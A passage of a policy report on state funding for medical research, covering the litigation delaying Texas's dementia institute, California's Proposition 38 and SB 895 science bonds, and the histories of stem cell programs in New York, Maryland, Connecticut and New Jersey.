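Legislators had anticipated the problem, and the Texas Senate voted three times in 2025 to let amendments take effect while a contest was pending. The first bill, SB 1539, did not pass the House during the regular session. Senators then added its provisions to a larger bill on the courts, SB 2878, which Abbott vetoed for unrelated reasons. The third attempt, HB 16, passed in a special session in September, and Abbott signed it.

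House Bill 16 took effect on December 4, three weeks after the plaintiffs filed their suit. Patrick blamed the delay on the Texas constitution, which normally makes a new law wait until 90 days after the session ends. But legislators can waive the wait with a two-thirds vote of all members in each house, the same majority they needed to put DPRIT on the ballot. If SB 1539 had passed in the regular session, which ended in early June, it would normally have taken effect well before the election.

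The new law makes DPRIT's delay a poor guide to later Texas measures. Opponents can still contest an election, but they can't hold up an amendment just by filing suit. They would need a court to rule for them, as one did on the county bonds.

### The dismissal and the appeal

At the first hearing, on December 2, 2025, Judge Maya Guerra Gamble found after 21 minutes that Huggins had not served all the defendants, and she refused to consider an injunction that day. On February 4, 2026, Judge Jan Soifer heard two hours of argument on whether Huggins and Silvester, the two remaining plaintiffs, could bring the case. Soifer dismissed it and denied the injunction, Langford reported.

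The state had argued that the voters lacked standing, the right to bring a case, which usually requires a specific injury that the general public does not share. In their original filing, the voters had described the "$3 billion diversion of general revenue" as a distinct injury to them as taxpayers, but every other Texas taxpayer could claim the same injury.

Soifer did not explain her decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas $3 Billion Dementia Research Fund Survives Voter Challenge* (2026). Texas Policy Research's *Dementia Prevention Proposition Still on Hold After Court Ruling* says instead that the plaintiffs failed to meet the high standard of proof for overturning an election. That is probably wrong, since the hearing was about their right to sue. The difference matters for the appeal because, if the higher court decides that they do have standing, it could send the case back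 for a trial on the voting machines, causing more delay.

The dismissal did not release the money because the voters could still appeal. They took the case to the 15th Court of Appeals, which hears appeals involving the state government. In June 2026, the Texas Tribune's *Texas' big health priorities* (2026) reported that the comptroller's office had set the $3 billion aside and would leave it unspent until the case ended.

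The Alzheimer's Association and the American Heart Association filed a brief in September asking the court to uphold the dismissal. According to the Alzheimer's Association's *Organizations Unite to Defend Texas Dementia Research Initiative* (2026), they argued that DPRIT follows a proven Texas model, that its research matters to Texans' health, and that further delay harms the public. These are good reasons to decide quickly, but none is relevant to whether the voters had standing.

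The court had not ruled by mid-November 2026. The voters will probably lose, because their claims about the machines are weak and DPRIT won by a large majority. They could then ask the Texas Supreme Court to take the case, which might delay the money for several more months even if that court refused.

The clause that orders the $3 billion transfer expires on January 1, 2029. If the case were still open then, opponents could argue that the constitution no longer required the transfer. A delay that long seems unlikely, but the 2021 county bond amendment had already been held up for four years.

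Researchers are preparing for grants they can't yet apply for. Watson (2026), in *Moonshot Funding for Dementia*, describes scientists at the University of Texas at Austin planning a project to predict which Texans are most likely to suffer cognitive decline. DPRIT had not released the details of its grants by September 2026. Supporters also see DPRIT as a way to make up for cuts in federal research funding. ABC13's *A devastating disease* quotes Joseph Masdeu, a doctor who backed the measure, making this case before the election. He said that studies of rare dementias need researchers to pool their patients, and that DPRIT could bring more people and money to Texas while the National Institutes of Health was in difficulty.

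### The case against DPRIT and the attempts to repeal it

Texas Policy Research, which opposed Proposition 14, argues that the measure puts billions of dollars in spending outside the normal budget process. The group also argues that writing a permanent institute into the constitution weakens legislators' oversight and leaves them less flexibility when the state's needs change.

The argument about flexibility is sound. In a recession, legislators could not use the $3 billion to keep schools or hospitals open without asking the voters first. The claim about oversight is only half right, because legislators decide in every two-year budget whether DPRIT gets any money, and they can rewrite the law that governs its grants. They have much more control over DPRIT than California's legislature has over CIRM.

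Some legislators tried to abolish DPRIT before Texans had voted on it. During a special session in the summer of 2025, a bill titled *Relating to the repeal of the Dementia Prevention and Research Institute* (2025) proposed closing the institute and giving its money to the Texas Education Agency to lower school property taxes. The bill would have taken effect on December 1, 2025, but only if voters approved a matching constitutional amendment. Texans might therefore have voted on creating DPRIT and repealing it on the same day, but the repeal proposal did not reach the ballot.

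Property tax relief is popular in Texas, but $3 billion is about $100 per resident, and the state could spend it only once. School districts would need replacement money every year to keep their tax rates down.

A new attempt began after the November 2026 election. KRGV's *A $3 billion dementia fund languishes* (2026) describes a repeal effort in the legislature, apparently House Bill 822, and links it to Brian Harrison, a Republican representative from Midlothian. Harrison had attacked the DPRIT plan on the House floor in April 2025.

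Full repeal requires another constitutional amendment, which must get 100 votes in the House and 21 in the Senate before going to the voters. Repeal became much harder to pass without Democrats after the 2026 election, when they won control of the House for the first time since 2003 (Guo, 2026, *Senfronia Thompson says she has votes to be Texas House speaker*). Republicans can now hold at most 74 House seats, so even if all of them backed repeal, they would need at least 26 Democrats. In the Senate, where Republicans have a 19–12 majority, they would need two Democrats even if every Republican voted for repeal.

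Democrats have shown little sign of wanting to help. John Bucy, a Democratic representative from Austin, said in June that both parties supported DPRIT. He blamed Republicans for its troubles, saying they had "fanned the flames of conspiracy theories around elections" and that this was now holding up their own legislation.

DPRIT also lost its most powerful supporter in the election. Patrick was defeated, along with every other Republican running for statewide office (Klibanoff, 2026, *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance*). As lieutenant governor, he had presided over the Senate and could push DPRIT through it. His Democratic successor, Vikki Goodwin, may have much less influence because most of the office's power comes from Senate rules, which the Republican majority could rewrite (Rivera-Ramos, 2026, *Vikki Goodwin’s powers as Texas lieutenant governor, explained*).

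Losing a champion in the Senate matters more for DPRIT's budget than for its survival. Senators who lack the two-thirds vote needed to abolish the institute might still have the simple majority needed to keep its money out of the Senate's version of the budget. House Democrats would then have to bargain for the money. The next regular session opens in January 2027. If legislators leave DPRIT out of the budget they write that spring, its next regular chance at funding will come in 2029, even if it wins in court.

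## California's Proposition 38 of 2026 and the science bond set for 2028

On November 3, 2026, while Texas's dementia institute was still waiting for its money, Californians approved $8.4 billion in bonds for research on the immune system, almost as much as CIRM's two bonds combined. Gary Michelson, a billionaire physician and inventor, wrote the measure, Proposition 38. Half of the money will probably go to a nonprofit institute that he co-founded and chairs.

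Five weeks earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed Senate Bill 895, which puts a very different research bond before voters in March 2028. It would provide $7.5 billion for fields ranging from cancer to wildfires. Michelson could write his own rules as long as he collected enough signatures, but the sponsors of SB 895 needed a two-thirds vote in each house and the governor's approval. The bargaining took eight months and reduced their bond by two thirds.

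### Half the money for one institute

*California Immunology Research and Cures Initiative* (Michelson, 2025) directed the state's Department of Public Health to choose a single nonprofit institute and give it half of the bond money, about $4.2 billion. The text lists criteria for the institute but does not name it. CalMatters, a nonprofit news site, investigated and found only one that met them, the California Institute for Immunology and Immunotherapy in Los Angeles (*Is this proposition a $4 billion giveaway*, reprinted in Piedmont Exedra).

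| Requirement | The Los Angeles institute |
|---|---|
| A nonprofit founded for immunology research, in existence by January 1, 2025 | Nonprofit since 2022 |
| An agreement by the same date with a University of California campus whose health system has more than 3.5 million outpatient visits a year | UCLA had 4.1 million visits in 2025; the runner-up, San Francisco, had 3.4 million |
| Senior campus officials on its board | Four UCLA administrators |
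| A site of at least 200,000 square feet by January 1, 2026 | 360,000 to 500,000 square feet planned on UCLA property |
| At least $250 million in donations or pledges | A reported $250 million |
| At least $50 million each for rapid vaccine development and microbiome research | Michelson and his wife funded two programs with almost the same descriptions |

The deadline for the university agreement was almost ten months before Michelson filed the measure in October 2025, so no rival could have signed one to qualify. A UCLA spokesperson confirmed that no other nonprofit affiliated with the university could meet the criteria.

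Claudia Briggs, the campaign's spokesperson, denied that Michelson had tailored the measure to his institute. She said the criteria were meant to find an institute that already had money, space and a university partner and could speed up research immediately. Article II of the California Constitution may also explain why the measure lists criteria instead of naming an institute, since it forbids an initiative to name or identify a private corporation to perform any function. Naming the institute would have invited a lawsuit, and opponents could still argue that the criteria are precise enough to identify it.

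The chosen institute does not have to compete for its $4.2 billion. It can also borrow up to $100 million from the General Fund to get started, compared with $3 million for CIRM in 2004. When the institute states in writing that it needs money, the department must ask a finance committee to issue bonds. The committee consists of the treasurer, the controller and the director of finance, and its power to refuse is the state's strongest control over the institute. Unlike CIRM, the institute has no seats on the committee. But the measure sets no yearly limit on bond sales.

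### Grants for the council's own members

A new council will award the other half of the money as research grants. Seven University of California campuses each appoint a member, and those seven members choose 10 to 15 more from private universities and research institutes. Only institutions with a seat on the council can apply for its grants, and the university's campuses at Merced, Santa Barbara and Santa Cruz cannot get a seat.

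Members of the new council may not vote on grants to their own employers, but they may vote on grants to other members' employers. Critics of CIRM's board worried about vote trading, but that board also included patient advocates. Every member of the new council comes from an institution that can apply for the money. The council may set up expert panels to review applications but doesn't have to.

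Michelson's institute, which already has half of the money, also has a role in the other half. The council must confer with the institute before making final decisions, and every grant winner must offer it a substantial part in the research. Winners must also offer UCLA a substantial part in clinical trials, and UCLA's representative will chair the council for its first two years.

### Audits, discounts and repayment

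The institute must publish an annual report and hire an outside accounting firm to audit it every year. The state controller reviews the audit, and a six-member citizens' committee can make recommendations. Every five years the Department of Public Health checks whether the institute has kept to its agreement. The department can end the agreement only if violations seriously frustrate the measure's purposes and the institute has had a chance to correct them. The text contains no rule for who would then get the remaining money.

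The measure also declares that the institute is not a public agency, which exempts it from the state's laws on public records, open meetings and officials' conflicts of interest. Michelson's institute could therefore refuse a public records request like the one in 2007 that revealed a CIRM board member's letter lobbying for a grant to his own institute.

The 2 percent cap on administration that supporters advertised covers only the state's costs. Overhead on the council's grants normally can't exceed 20 percent, but the text sets no such limit for the institute.

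Californians should eventually get a discount on any drug that comes from the research. In the drug's first year on the market, its price in California can't exceed the price elsewhere in the country. After that, the California price must be at least 20 percent below the average in the other states. Robert Kaplan, a former associate director at the National Institutes of Health, warned in the official voter guide that companies might respond by selling in other states first.

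Supporters wrote in the California Secretary of State's guide, *Authorizes Bonds for Immunology Medical Research*, that Proposition 38 was "designed to pay for itself". Grant recipients, including the institute, owe the state 10 percent of what they earn from inventions. But they usually license a drug to a company and earn only a royalty, which the measure normally requires to be at least 10 percent of sales. At that minimum, the state would get 1 percent of sales.

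The cancer immunotherapy Keytruda had sales of $31.7 billion in 2025, according to *No on Proposition 38* by GrowSF, an advocacy group that opposes the measure. A new drug that sold as well would bring the state about $317 million a year at the minimum royalty, while the bonds will cost $500 million to $600 million a year to repay. Even with higher royalties, the state would need one of the world's best-selling drugs, and soon, to cover those payments. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 38* (2026) cautions that revenue could take decades to offset the cost.

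### The campaign for Proposition 38

Michelson, his policy center and Meyer Luskin, another co-founder of the institute, were the main funders of the petition. By October 22, two committees linked to Michelson had reported contributions of $58.2 million and $13 million, according to the California Secretary of State (2026). One committee may have passed money to the other, so supporters had raised between $58 million and $71 million, compared with $19.7 million for CIRM's renewal in 2020. Opponents had raised $11,990.

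Patient groups such as the Alzheimer's Association and the Michael J. Fox Foundation backed the measure. The immunologists' association AAI also backed it, its first endorsement of a state ballot initiative (AAI, 2026). Supporters argued that immunotherapy already cures some cancers and might cure other diseases, and that California needed stable funding while the federal government cut research spending.

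Kaplan, who wrote the opposing argument in the voter guide, objected to choosing research topics by election at all. He argued that campaigns favor well-known diseases over the best scientific opportunities, and that scientists need to be able to change direction as they learn more. Proposition 38 is especially rigid because at least $2.1 billion from each half must go to cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's.

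GrowSF added that private investors already put a lot of money into immunotherapy. This objection is weak against public funding of basic research, which companies seldom pay for, but it is stronger against Michelson's text. Under that text, the council must give the highest priority to projects likely to produce the most immediate therapies. Investors are most likely to fund those projects anyway.

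The Associated Press called the result on November 9, with 54.2 percent in favor at that point, according to the Daily Bruin's *Prop 38 passes, authorizing $8.4B bond for immunology and immunotherapy research* (2026). That share was about three points higher than the vote for CIRM's renewal in 2020.

### An institute without a chief executive

The institute had three employees in September 2026, although it had planned to have 51 by 2025, according to *This institute could get $4 billion from a CA ballot measure* (Zinshteyn, 2026). Three weeks after the election it had no chief executive, according to LAist. Its future home, the UCLA Research Park, is still under construction and may not be fully occupied until 2035.

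The criteria cover donations, floor space and hospital visits but not staff, leadership or scientific results, so the department could not reject the institute for being unprepared if it met them. This undercuts Briggs's explanation that the criteria would identify an institute ready to start at once.

The department must choose within 90 days of the measure taking effect. California initiatives take effect five days after the secretary of state files the official results, normally in mid-December, so the deadline should fall around mid-March 2027. Officials can still slow the funding, because the department decides when to release the start-up loan and the finance committee can sell bonds in small batches until the institute has hired people to spend the proceeds.

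A lawsuit could also cause delay. In 2007 the Court of Appeal rejected the claim that Proposition 71 gave public money to a body outside the state's control, partly because CIRM was a state agency with publicly appointed overseers. An institute that is expressly not a public agency cannot use that defense. The state could reply that it already funds research at private universities, and that the funding agreement and audits restrict the money to its public purpose.

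### How SB 895 shrank from $23 billion to $7.5 billion

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, announced SB 895 on January 16, 2026, with a third of the legislature as co-authors, according to the UCSD Guardian (2026). The University of California and the United Auto Workers, which represents the university's graduate student researchers, sponsored the bill. The two often oppose each other, but both stood to gain because research grants also pay graduate students.

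| Date in 2026 | Size of bond | Event |
|---|---|---|
| January 16 | $23 billion | Wiener announces the bill for the November 2026 ballot |
| May 14 | $12 billion | Senators reduce the bond in committee |
| May 27 | $12 billion | The Senate passes the bill, 29 to 9 |
| Summer | $5 billion | Legislators cut the bond again after it misses the June 25 ballot deadline |
| August 31 | $7.5 billion | Both houses pass the final version |
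| September 30 | $7.5 billion | Newsom signs it |

The bill stalled in the Assembly, whose leaders were prioritizing an $11.25 billion housing bond for November. Supporters of that bond feared that voters would reject it if another large bond were on the same ballot. Wiener later acknowledged the concern, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Should California backfill science funding Trump cut*. Moving the science bond to March 2028 removed the conflict, and in August legislative leaders and Newsom agreed on $7.5 billion.

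The bill passed its final Senate vote 28 to 9, with 27 votes required. Losing two supporters would have defeated it, so Wiener had good reason to accept a smaller bond and a later election.

### The foundation and its council

If voters approve the bond, the state will create the California Foundation for Science and Health Research. The final law, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 895* (2026), lets the foundation fund universities, companies and other research organizations. The 14 fields it can fund include medicine, climate, agriculture, earthquakes and "emerging technologies", which might cover AI safety.

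A 15-member council sets priorities and chooses the projects. The governor appoints nine members, including a graduate researcher and a postdoctoral scholar, and legislative leaders appoint two. The University of California, the California State University, the private colleges' association and the California Council on Science and Technology each fill one seat. Members must withdraw from decisions in which they have a financial interest, and the council must award all grants in public.

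Every award must depend partly on a competitive scientific review. The council can set up expert panels to do this, and panelists cannot have a working or commercial relationship with an applicant they review. These rules resemble CIRM's, but most council members need not come from institutions that apply for grants.

The law reserves some of the money:

- **Buildings.** The California State University gets $750 million for research facilities and the University of California gets $250 million.
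- **Cal-ARPA.** At least $750 million goes to ambitious projects modeled on the federal government's advanced research agencies. The foundation can allocate no more than $112.5 million of this a year, so the program will last almost seven years.
- **Commercialization.** At least $250 million helps turn research into products, with preference for projects that could create jobs in California.

The bargaining also weakened some promises to patients. The $12 billion version required discounts on drugs from the research and let the state manufacture them, according to *Senate Passes Science Bond by Senator Wiener*, from the senator's office. The final law drops both provisions. It instead requires grant recipients to submit plans for making their inventions affordable, and lets the council decide the state's share of the revenue. This flexible rule may deter fewer companies than Proposition 38's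 fixed discount, but patients can't yet know how much it will help them.

### Federal cuts as a reason to borrow

In 2025 the Trump administration suspended or cancelled more than 1,000 California grants from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. It admitted in court that it had searched grants in bulk for terms related to diversity and climate change. It also froze $584 million in research funding at UCLA, alleging that the university had allowed antisemitism, affirmative action and transgender women in women's sports.

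A federal judge temporarily restored most of the UCLA grants that August and September, and in November barred similar action against any University of California campus, the Daily Bruin (2026) reported. Court orders have also restored most of the other grants. The administration has since lost its last major attempt to cancel hundreds of the university's grants, according to a summary on KALW's *Mikhail Zinshteyn* page.

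SB 895 requires the foundation to prioritize research affected by federal cuts, but the money will arrive too late for a laboratory that lost a grant in 2025. After a vote in March 2028, the governor must appoint a director and council, and the council must write its rules on affordability before the first award. Grants seem unlikely before late 2028, a few months before President Trump's term ends.

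The bond is also small compared with the federal funding it would have to replace. The University of California (UC) alone received about $3 billion in federal research grants in 2024–25. SB 895 would leave about $6.3 billion for the whole state after buildings and administration, roughly two years of UC's federal grants.

The better argument for the bond is that federal support may become less reliable for many years. The administration has proposed letting political appointees decide which grants to fund, and some leading American scientists have already moved abroad. A state fund could keep some leading scientists in California even if courts restored every cancelled grant. Proposition 38 does less to solve this problem. Its campaign cited the federal cuts, but its text does not mention them and gives no priority to researchers who lost grants.

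### What each route cost

| | Proposition 38 | SB 895 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules | Michelson | Wiener, legislators and the governor |
| From filing or announcement to election | About 12 months | About 26 months |
| Who can get money | One institute and the 17 to 22 institutions on the council | Universities, companies and other research organizations |
| Who decides on bond sales | Treasurer, controller and director of finance | The same three, the foundation's director and two council members |
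| Later changes by legislators | Two thirds of each house and the governor, but not to who gets the money | Two thirds of each house and the governor, in keeping with the law's intent |

Michelson's route was faster but much more expensive. His side spent heavily on a single election, while Wiener's coalition did not have to pay for signatures. The coalition will still need money for a campaign in 2028, and voters could reject the bond even after the bargaining.

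SB 895 gives the governor unusual power. The governor appoints most of the council and the foundation's director. Four of the six finance committee members (the director of finance, the foundation's director and the two council members) owe their seats to the governor. A governor who lost interest in the research could stop bond sales without asking the legislature. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a successor who took no part in the August deal will make the first appointments.

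Legislators can also take away the money from SB 895 more easily, because they wrote the bond act and can later reduce it to the amount the state has already borrowed. They have much less power over Proposition 38, which bars them from changing how the state divides the proceeds. If the immunology institute still has no leader or laboratories in a few years, legislators would need another popular vote to give its share to the universities.

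## State stem cell programs funded by legislatures

New York, Maryland and Connecticut also funded stem cell research after the federal limits of 2001, but their legislatures created and funded the programs without a popular vote. New Jersey's legislature did the same at first, then asked voters to approve a $450 million bond, which they rejected. These states are the closest comparison group for CIRM because they funded the same science over much the same years.

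| | New York | Maryland | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding began | 2007 | 2007 | 2006 |
| Amount planned | $600 million over 11 years | No fixed sum | $100 million over 10 years |
| Source | Yearly appropriations | Yearly appropriations | Tobacco settlement money |
| Amount awarded | $396 million | Nearly $250 million by 2026 | $78.6 million by June 2013 |
| Later history | No new grants after March 2021 | Still making grants | Moved to another agency in 2014 |

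### New York's $600 million plan

New York State Stem Cell Science, known as NYSTEM, was the largest state program outside California. The state planned to spend $100 million in the first year and $50 million in each of the next ten, according to the Associated Medical Schools of New York's *Report on The Empire State Stem Cell Program* (2012). A board chaired by the state health commissioner awarded the grants. But the law, quoted in the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A7984*, made the grants "subject to annual appropriations", so later legislatures did not have to follow the 11-year plan.

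Legislators followed the plan for three years, then cut the yearly budget to $44.8 million in 2010–11. The budget was the same when the program ended. If it did not change in between, the cut reduced NYSTEM's funding by about $42 million over the rest of the 11 years. According to the Wadsworth Center, the state's public health laboratory, the program made 372 awards worth $396 million, which was $204 million less than planned. Most of the shortfall must have been money that legislators approved but the program did not award.

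Awards slowed badly after 2016. That year the board stopped meeting and stopped reporting its spending online, and scientists who had applied for grants did not receive them until 2018, after several meetings in the governor's office. Cook, in *New York axes stem cell funding in this year's budget*, relays this account from the journal Science. In 2020 the health department invited applications for another $50 million, enough for about 70 projects over three years, but never awarded any of it. *Testimony of Jonathan Teyan, Chief Operating Officer, AMSNY at Budget Hearing* (2021) states that some scientists had passed up other grants to apply.

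Governor Andrew Cuomo proposed ending NYSTEM in early 2021, and the legislature agreed that April. The budget bill stopped new grants and let existing contracts run until 2025. *In blow to health care's innovation economy, state cancels funding* (Kaufman, 2021) quotes the budget office's explanation that universities and companies would carry on the research and the health department would concentrate on direct services. The pandemic probably made that argument easier to accept. The original case for state funding had also weakened after the federal limits eased in 2009, and New York had turned toward commercial projects, announcing a $650 million life sciences initiative in 2016.

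NYSTEM had already run past its planned end, around 2018, but its closure was hard on laboratories that had expected to apply again. In 2022, Crain's New York reported in *Stem cell research hits inflection point* that Erika Bach, a biochemist at New York University, had dismissed two of her five researchers. Todd Evans of Weill Cornell Medicine had put a possible treatment for sickle cell disease on hold just as it became ready for clinical trials, and one of his best junior colleagues had left for a California university. These few examples don't show how common such losses were.

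NYSTEM ended even though it had funded research behind BlueRock Therapeutics, which Bayer bought in 2019 at a valuation of about $1 billion.

Some New York politicians had wanted stronger protection from the start. The New York State Senate's *New York Stem Cell Research Institute act* (2009), introduced by six Democratic senators, borrowed heavily from Proposition 71. It would have created an institute with a continuous appropriation if voters approved $1 billion in bonds that November. The bill died without a floor vote, according to LegiScan's *NY S01133* (2009).

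In *Empire Biomedical Research Institute (EBRI)* (2025), the Associated Medical Schools of New York tried again with a much larger request of $6 billion over ten years and cited California and Texas as competitors for scientists. Governor Kathy Hochul left the institute out of her January 2026 budget and offered a $65 million biotechnology initiative instead, according to WAMC's *New proposal aims to secure future of biomedical research in New York* (2026).

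### Maryland's yearly appropriations

Maryland gave its program even less legal protection. A 2005 bill in the General Assembly would have required the governor to include money for stem cell research in every budget, but the act that passed in 2006 provides only that the governor "may" do so. The Maryland Stem Cell Research Fund is still making grants nonetheless.

The fund had about $12.4 million in fiscal year 2010 and $2 million more in 2011, and the governor proposed a return to $12.4 million for 2012, according to Ellick (2011), an analyst for the legislature. Demand was growing much faster than funding. In 2010 the fund supported 40 of 141 applications, and for 2011 it received 255 letters of intent from scientists.

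Its low point came between 2018 and 2021. The first two rows below use totals from the Sage Policy Group, a consulting firm that the fund hired. The last row also uses the 2026 total in Pulse 2.0's *Maryland Stem Cell Research Commission*.

| Period | Awarded | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2017 | About $140 million | About $13 million |
| 2018–2021 | Just over $30 million | About $8 million |
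| 2022–2026 | Nearly $80 million | About $16 million |

The recovery had begun by 2023, when the fund reported a notable rise in the number and amount of its awards. But inflation since 2010 has absorbed much of the gain.

Maryland's budget for the program is unreliable, but its grants average about $330,000, so in a bad year the fund can make fewer new awards without abandoning a half-finished project. The fund is too small to do much of what CIRM does. The single clinical trial that CIRM's board rejected in September 2026 would have cost $12 million, almost as much as the $12.6 million round Maryland announced that year. The program's small size probably also helped it survive, because closing it would have saved the state very little.

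### Connecticut's tobacco money

In 2005 Governor Jodi Rell of Connecticut, a Republican, asked for $20 million over two years for stem cell research. The Democratic state Senate extended this to $10 million a year for ten years, according to SSTI, an organization that follows state science policy. The money came from tobacco companies' payments to states under a 1998 legal settlement.

Connecticut's statute, as reprinted by the state, provided that "not less than ten million dollars shall be available" for stem cell research every year until June 2015. Later legislators could have repealed this requirement by a simple majority, but they kept it even during a recession.

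Connecticut's program kept close to its schedule. The law provided $20 million at the start and $10 million in each fiscal year from 2008, which adds up to $80 million by June 2013. By then the state had allocated $78.64 million, according to the State of Connecticut's *Stem Cell Research Program*. None of the other programs, including CIRM, paid out so evenly. Support from both parties and a separate source of money may explain this, though $10 million a year was also a small commitment.

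Conflicts of interest were as much of a problem in Connecticut as in California. Reynolds (2006), in *Stem Cell Gold Rush*, objected that the law filled two thirds of the grant committee with people involved in stem cell research, who were likely to want grants themselves.

In 2014 Connecticut transferred its stem cell program to Connecticut Innovations, the state's agency for investing in new companies. That May the governor signed the General Assembly's *An Act Authorizing And Adjusting Bonds Of The State For Capital Improvements* (2014), which also covered a Regenerative Medicine Research Fund. The legislature can authorize bonds without a popular vote, so the state could borrow for research without a campaign like Klein's in California.

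### New Jersey's failed bond

In 2004, New Jersey became the first state to fund embryonic stem cell research. By 2005 its legislature had approved $150 million to build a stem cell institute, according to *Follow the Money*. A bond was to pay for the scientists' grants. In July 2007 Governor Jon Corzine signed a law asking voters to approve $450 million over ten years.

Abortion opponents sued to remove the question from the ballot, arguing that it should have mentioned human cloning and the risk to property taxes. A three-judge appeals court unanimously rejected both claims less than two weeks before the election, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Stem-cell issue is OK on ballot, N.J. court rules* (2007) reported.

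The bond led 57 to 36 percent in one poll (Ballotpedia, *New Jersey Public Question Two (2007)*), but it lost 53 to 47 on November 6. New Jersey voters had not rejected a statewide question in 17 years (McCook, 2007, *NJ nixes stem cell research*).

Most commentators attributed the bond's defeat to financial concerns. Critics said New Jersey could not add to a debt of $30 billion. Corzine had argued that the research would bring jobs and tax revenue, but Ingrid Reed, a Rutgers political scientist cited in IPBiz's *New Jersey voters reject bond measure on stem cell research* (2007), thought the result showed that voters did not believe him. The same day, voters also rejected a constitutional amendment to reserve part of the sales tax for property tax relief, by 682,014 votes to 609,907, according to the State of New Jersey's *Ballot Questions Tally For November 2007 General Election* (2007).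 The amendment had nothing to do with embryos, so its defeat supports the view that voters distrusted the state's handling of money.

Religious opposition mattered too. Baptist Press credited the result to an alliance of anti-abortion voters and people who opposed debt and taxes. In a race this close, either group could have made the difference. *Stem Cell Research in New Jersey* (Reynolds 2007) notes that the bond campaign also had fewer volunteers than the campaigns for the California and Missouri measures because the question came from the legislature.

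On the same day, Texans approved almost seven times as much money for CPRIT, and more than twice as much per resident. The Bond Buyer's *Bonds get thumbs up across US* reported that voters across the country approved 84 percent of the roughly $29 billion in bonds on their ballots, so they were not rejecting borrowing in general. The Texas measure had the advantage of addressing cancer, and it did not depend on research that a large religious movement opposed.

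The vote left New Jersey with a plan for laboratories but no dependable funding for the people who would work in them, and its grant program had ended by 2015. A referendum can therefore put a program's funding at risk as well as protect it. New York funded research for about 13 years without holding one.

### Comparing the states' publications

The best-known comparison of these programs began as a class project at Georgia Tech. Hillary Alberta, Aaron Levine and colleagues published it in *Cell Stem Cell* in February 2015. According to Georgia Tech's *State funding boosts stem cell research in California, other states*, they counted American papers on embryonic stem cells and on induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists make by reprogramming adult cells. They then calculated the share with at least one author in California, Connecticut, Maryland or New York.

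The researchers compared each state's share of stem cell papers with its share of papers on cancer and on RNA interference, a natural process that switches off genes. None of the four states had a special program for either comparison field. If a state did much better in stem cells than in these fields, its stem cell program might explain the difference. The researchers also checked which papers acknowledged state funding.

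In 2012–13, California had authors on 42 percent of embryonic stem cell papers but only 18 percent of cancer papers. More than half of these stem cell papers acknowledged state money. Connecticut had done very little embryonic stem cell research before 2006, but its share then grew, and about two thirds of its papers acknowledged the state program.

Maryland's and New York's shares of stem cell papers were about the same as their shares of other papers. Each state's funding appeared in roughly 3 percent of the embryonic stem cell papers in the study from 2010 to 2013, compared with more than 20 percent for California's. Levine thought maintaining a state's share might still count as a success, since one state's share can grow only if another's shrinks.

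However, California already had authors on about 25 percent of embryonic stem cell papers in 2002–03, before Proposition 71, according to excerpts in California Stem Cell Report (2015). Its share of cancer and RNA interference papers stayed between 15 and 18 percent throughout, as CIRM's *Investing in research advances stem cell science* notes. California's share of embryonic stem cell papers therefore exceeded its share in those fields by about 8 percentage points before the program and 24 points by 2012–13, so roughly a third of the later gap may have had nothing to do with CIRM. That estimate is uncertain because so few embryonic stem cell papers were published in the early years that a handful more or less would have changed California's share.

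Much of the work California funded could also have competed for federal grants. Levine found in 2010 that only 18 percent of the state's grant money had gone to projects clearly ineligible for federal funding.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) compared larger groups of states, using 1,847 embryonic stem cell papers from around the world. It grouped California, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which began funding in 2005 or 2006, separately from Maryland and New York, which started a year or two later. Both groups and the states without programs followed similar trends until about 2007. After that, output rose steeply in the early group and fell in the states without programs. Maryland and New York lost ground at first and recovered once their grants began.

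The split came too soon for grants to have caused all of it, so it is weaker evidence for state funding than it looks. CIRM approved its first research grants in February 2007, and only about 3 percent of American embryonic stem cell papers from 2006–07 acknowledged California state funding. Existing strengths probably explain part of the early rise. Scientists may also have moved into the field, or to California, because they expected $3 billion in grants.

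The results depend on the years and type of cell studied. The later paper *State performance in pluripotent and adult stem cell research, 2009-2016* (2018) combined embryonic and induced stem cells, and found that Maryland, Massachusetts and Wisconsin did better than expected, as did California and Connecticut. Vakili and colleagues had counted Wisconsin among the states that never funded embryonic research. James Thomson first isolated human embryonic stem cells there in 1998, and his laboratory's work may explain the state's later performance.

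### Whether stability mattered apart from the amount

California's lead can't show whether stable funding matters, because its funding was both better protected and far larger, at about $80 per resident compared with about $30 in the New York and Connecticut plans.

New York and Connecticut seem a better pair to compare, because they planned to spend similar amounts per resident but Connecticut made the firmer promise. Only Connecticut's share of papers rose above what its other research would predict, but the two states also differed in how much they had awarded and what science they funded. New York started later and had awarded only about $11 per resident by April 2012, while Connecticut had awarded $22 by June 2013. According to *States now fund majority of human embryonic stem cell research* (2010), 97 percent of Connecticut's grants supported embryonic work, compared with 21 percent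 of New York's. If those shares held, Connecticut had put about $21 per resident into embryonic research and New York a little over $2. A gap that large could explain the difference in embryonic papers even if stable funding had no effect.

Maryland and Connecticut had similar yearly budgets, roughly $12 million and $10 million, but only Connecticut's was fixed in advance. Connecticut did better in the 2015 study, but both did well in the later one. Maryland also faced a harder test because the National Institutes of Health has its own laboratories there. They publish a great deal on cancer, which raises the share of papers that Maryland's stem cell scientists had to beat.

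A bigger obstacle is that the two main comparisons of individual states end in 2013 and 2016, before New York's long delays and Maryland's years of lowest funding. New York's budget had fallen by only about a tenth during the period they cover. Because the programs compared were all fairly steady, the comparisons provide almost no evidence about what happens to research when funding becomes unreliable.

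The closure of New York's stem cell program, NYSTEM, could be used to study how advance warning of a funding cut affects laboratories. Some NYSTEM contracts ended soon after the legislature stopped new grants in 2021, which left laboratories little time to find other money, while others could run as late as 2025. Researchers could match laboratories from the two groups that had grants of similar size and compare how many staff they lost and how many papers they published afterward. Any difference would be mostly due to how much warning they had.

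## What borrowing for research costs

The cost of California's borrowing for research is easier to estimate than the benefit of stable funding, the size of which comparisons between states can't show. Official estimates of the total repayment range from about 1.2 to 2 times the amount borrowed. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about interest rates and how quickly the state will repay.

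### The official estimates

The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated the cost of all three research measures for the official voter guides:

| | Proposition 71 (2004) | Proposition 14 (2020) | Proposition 38 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
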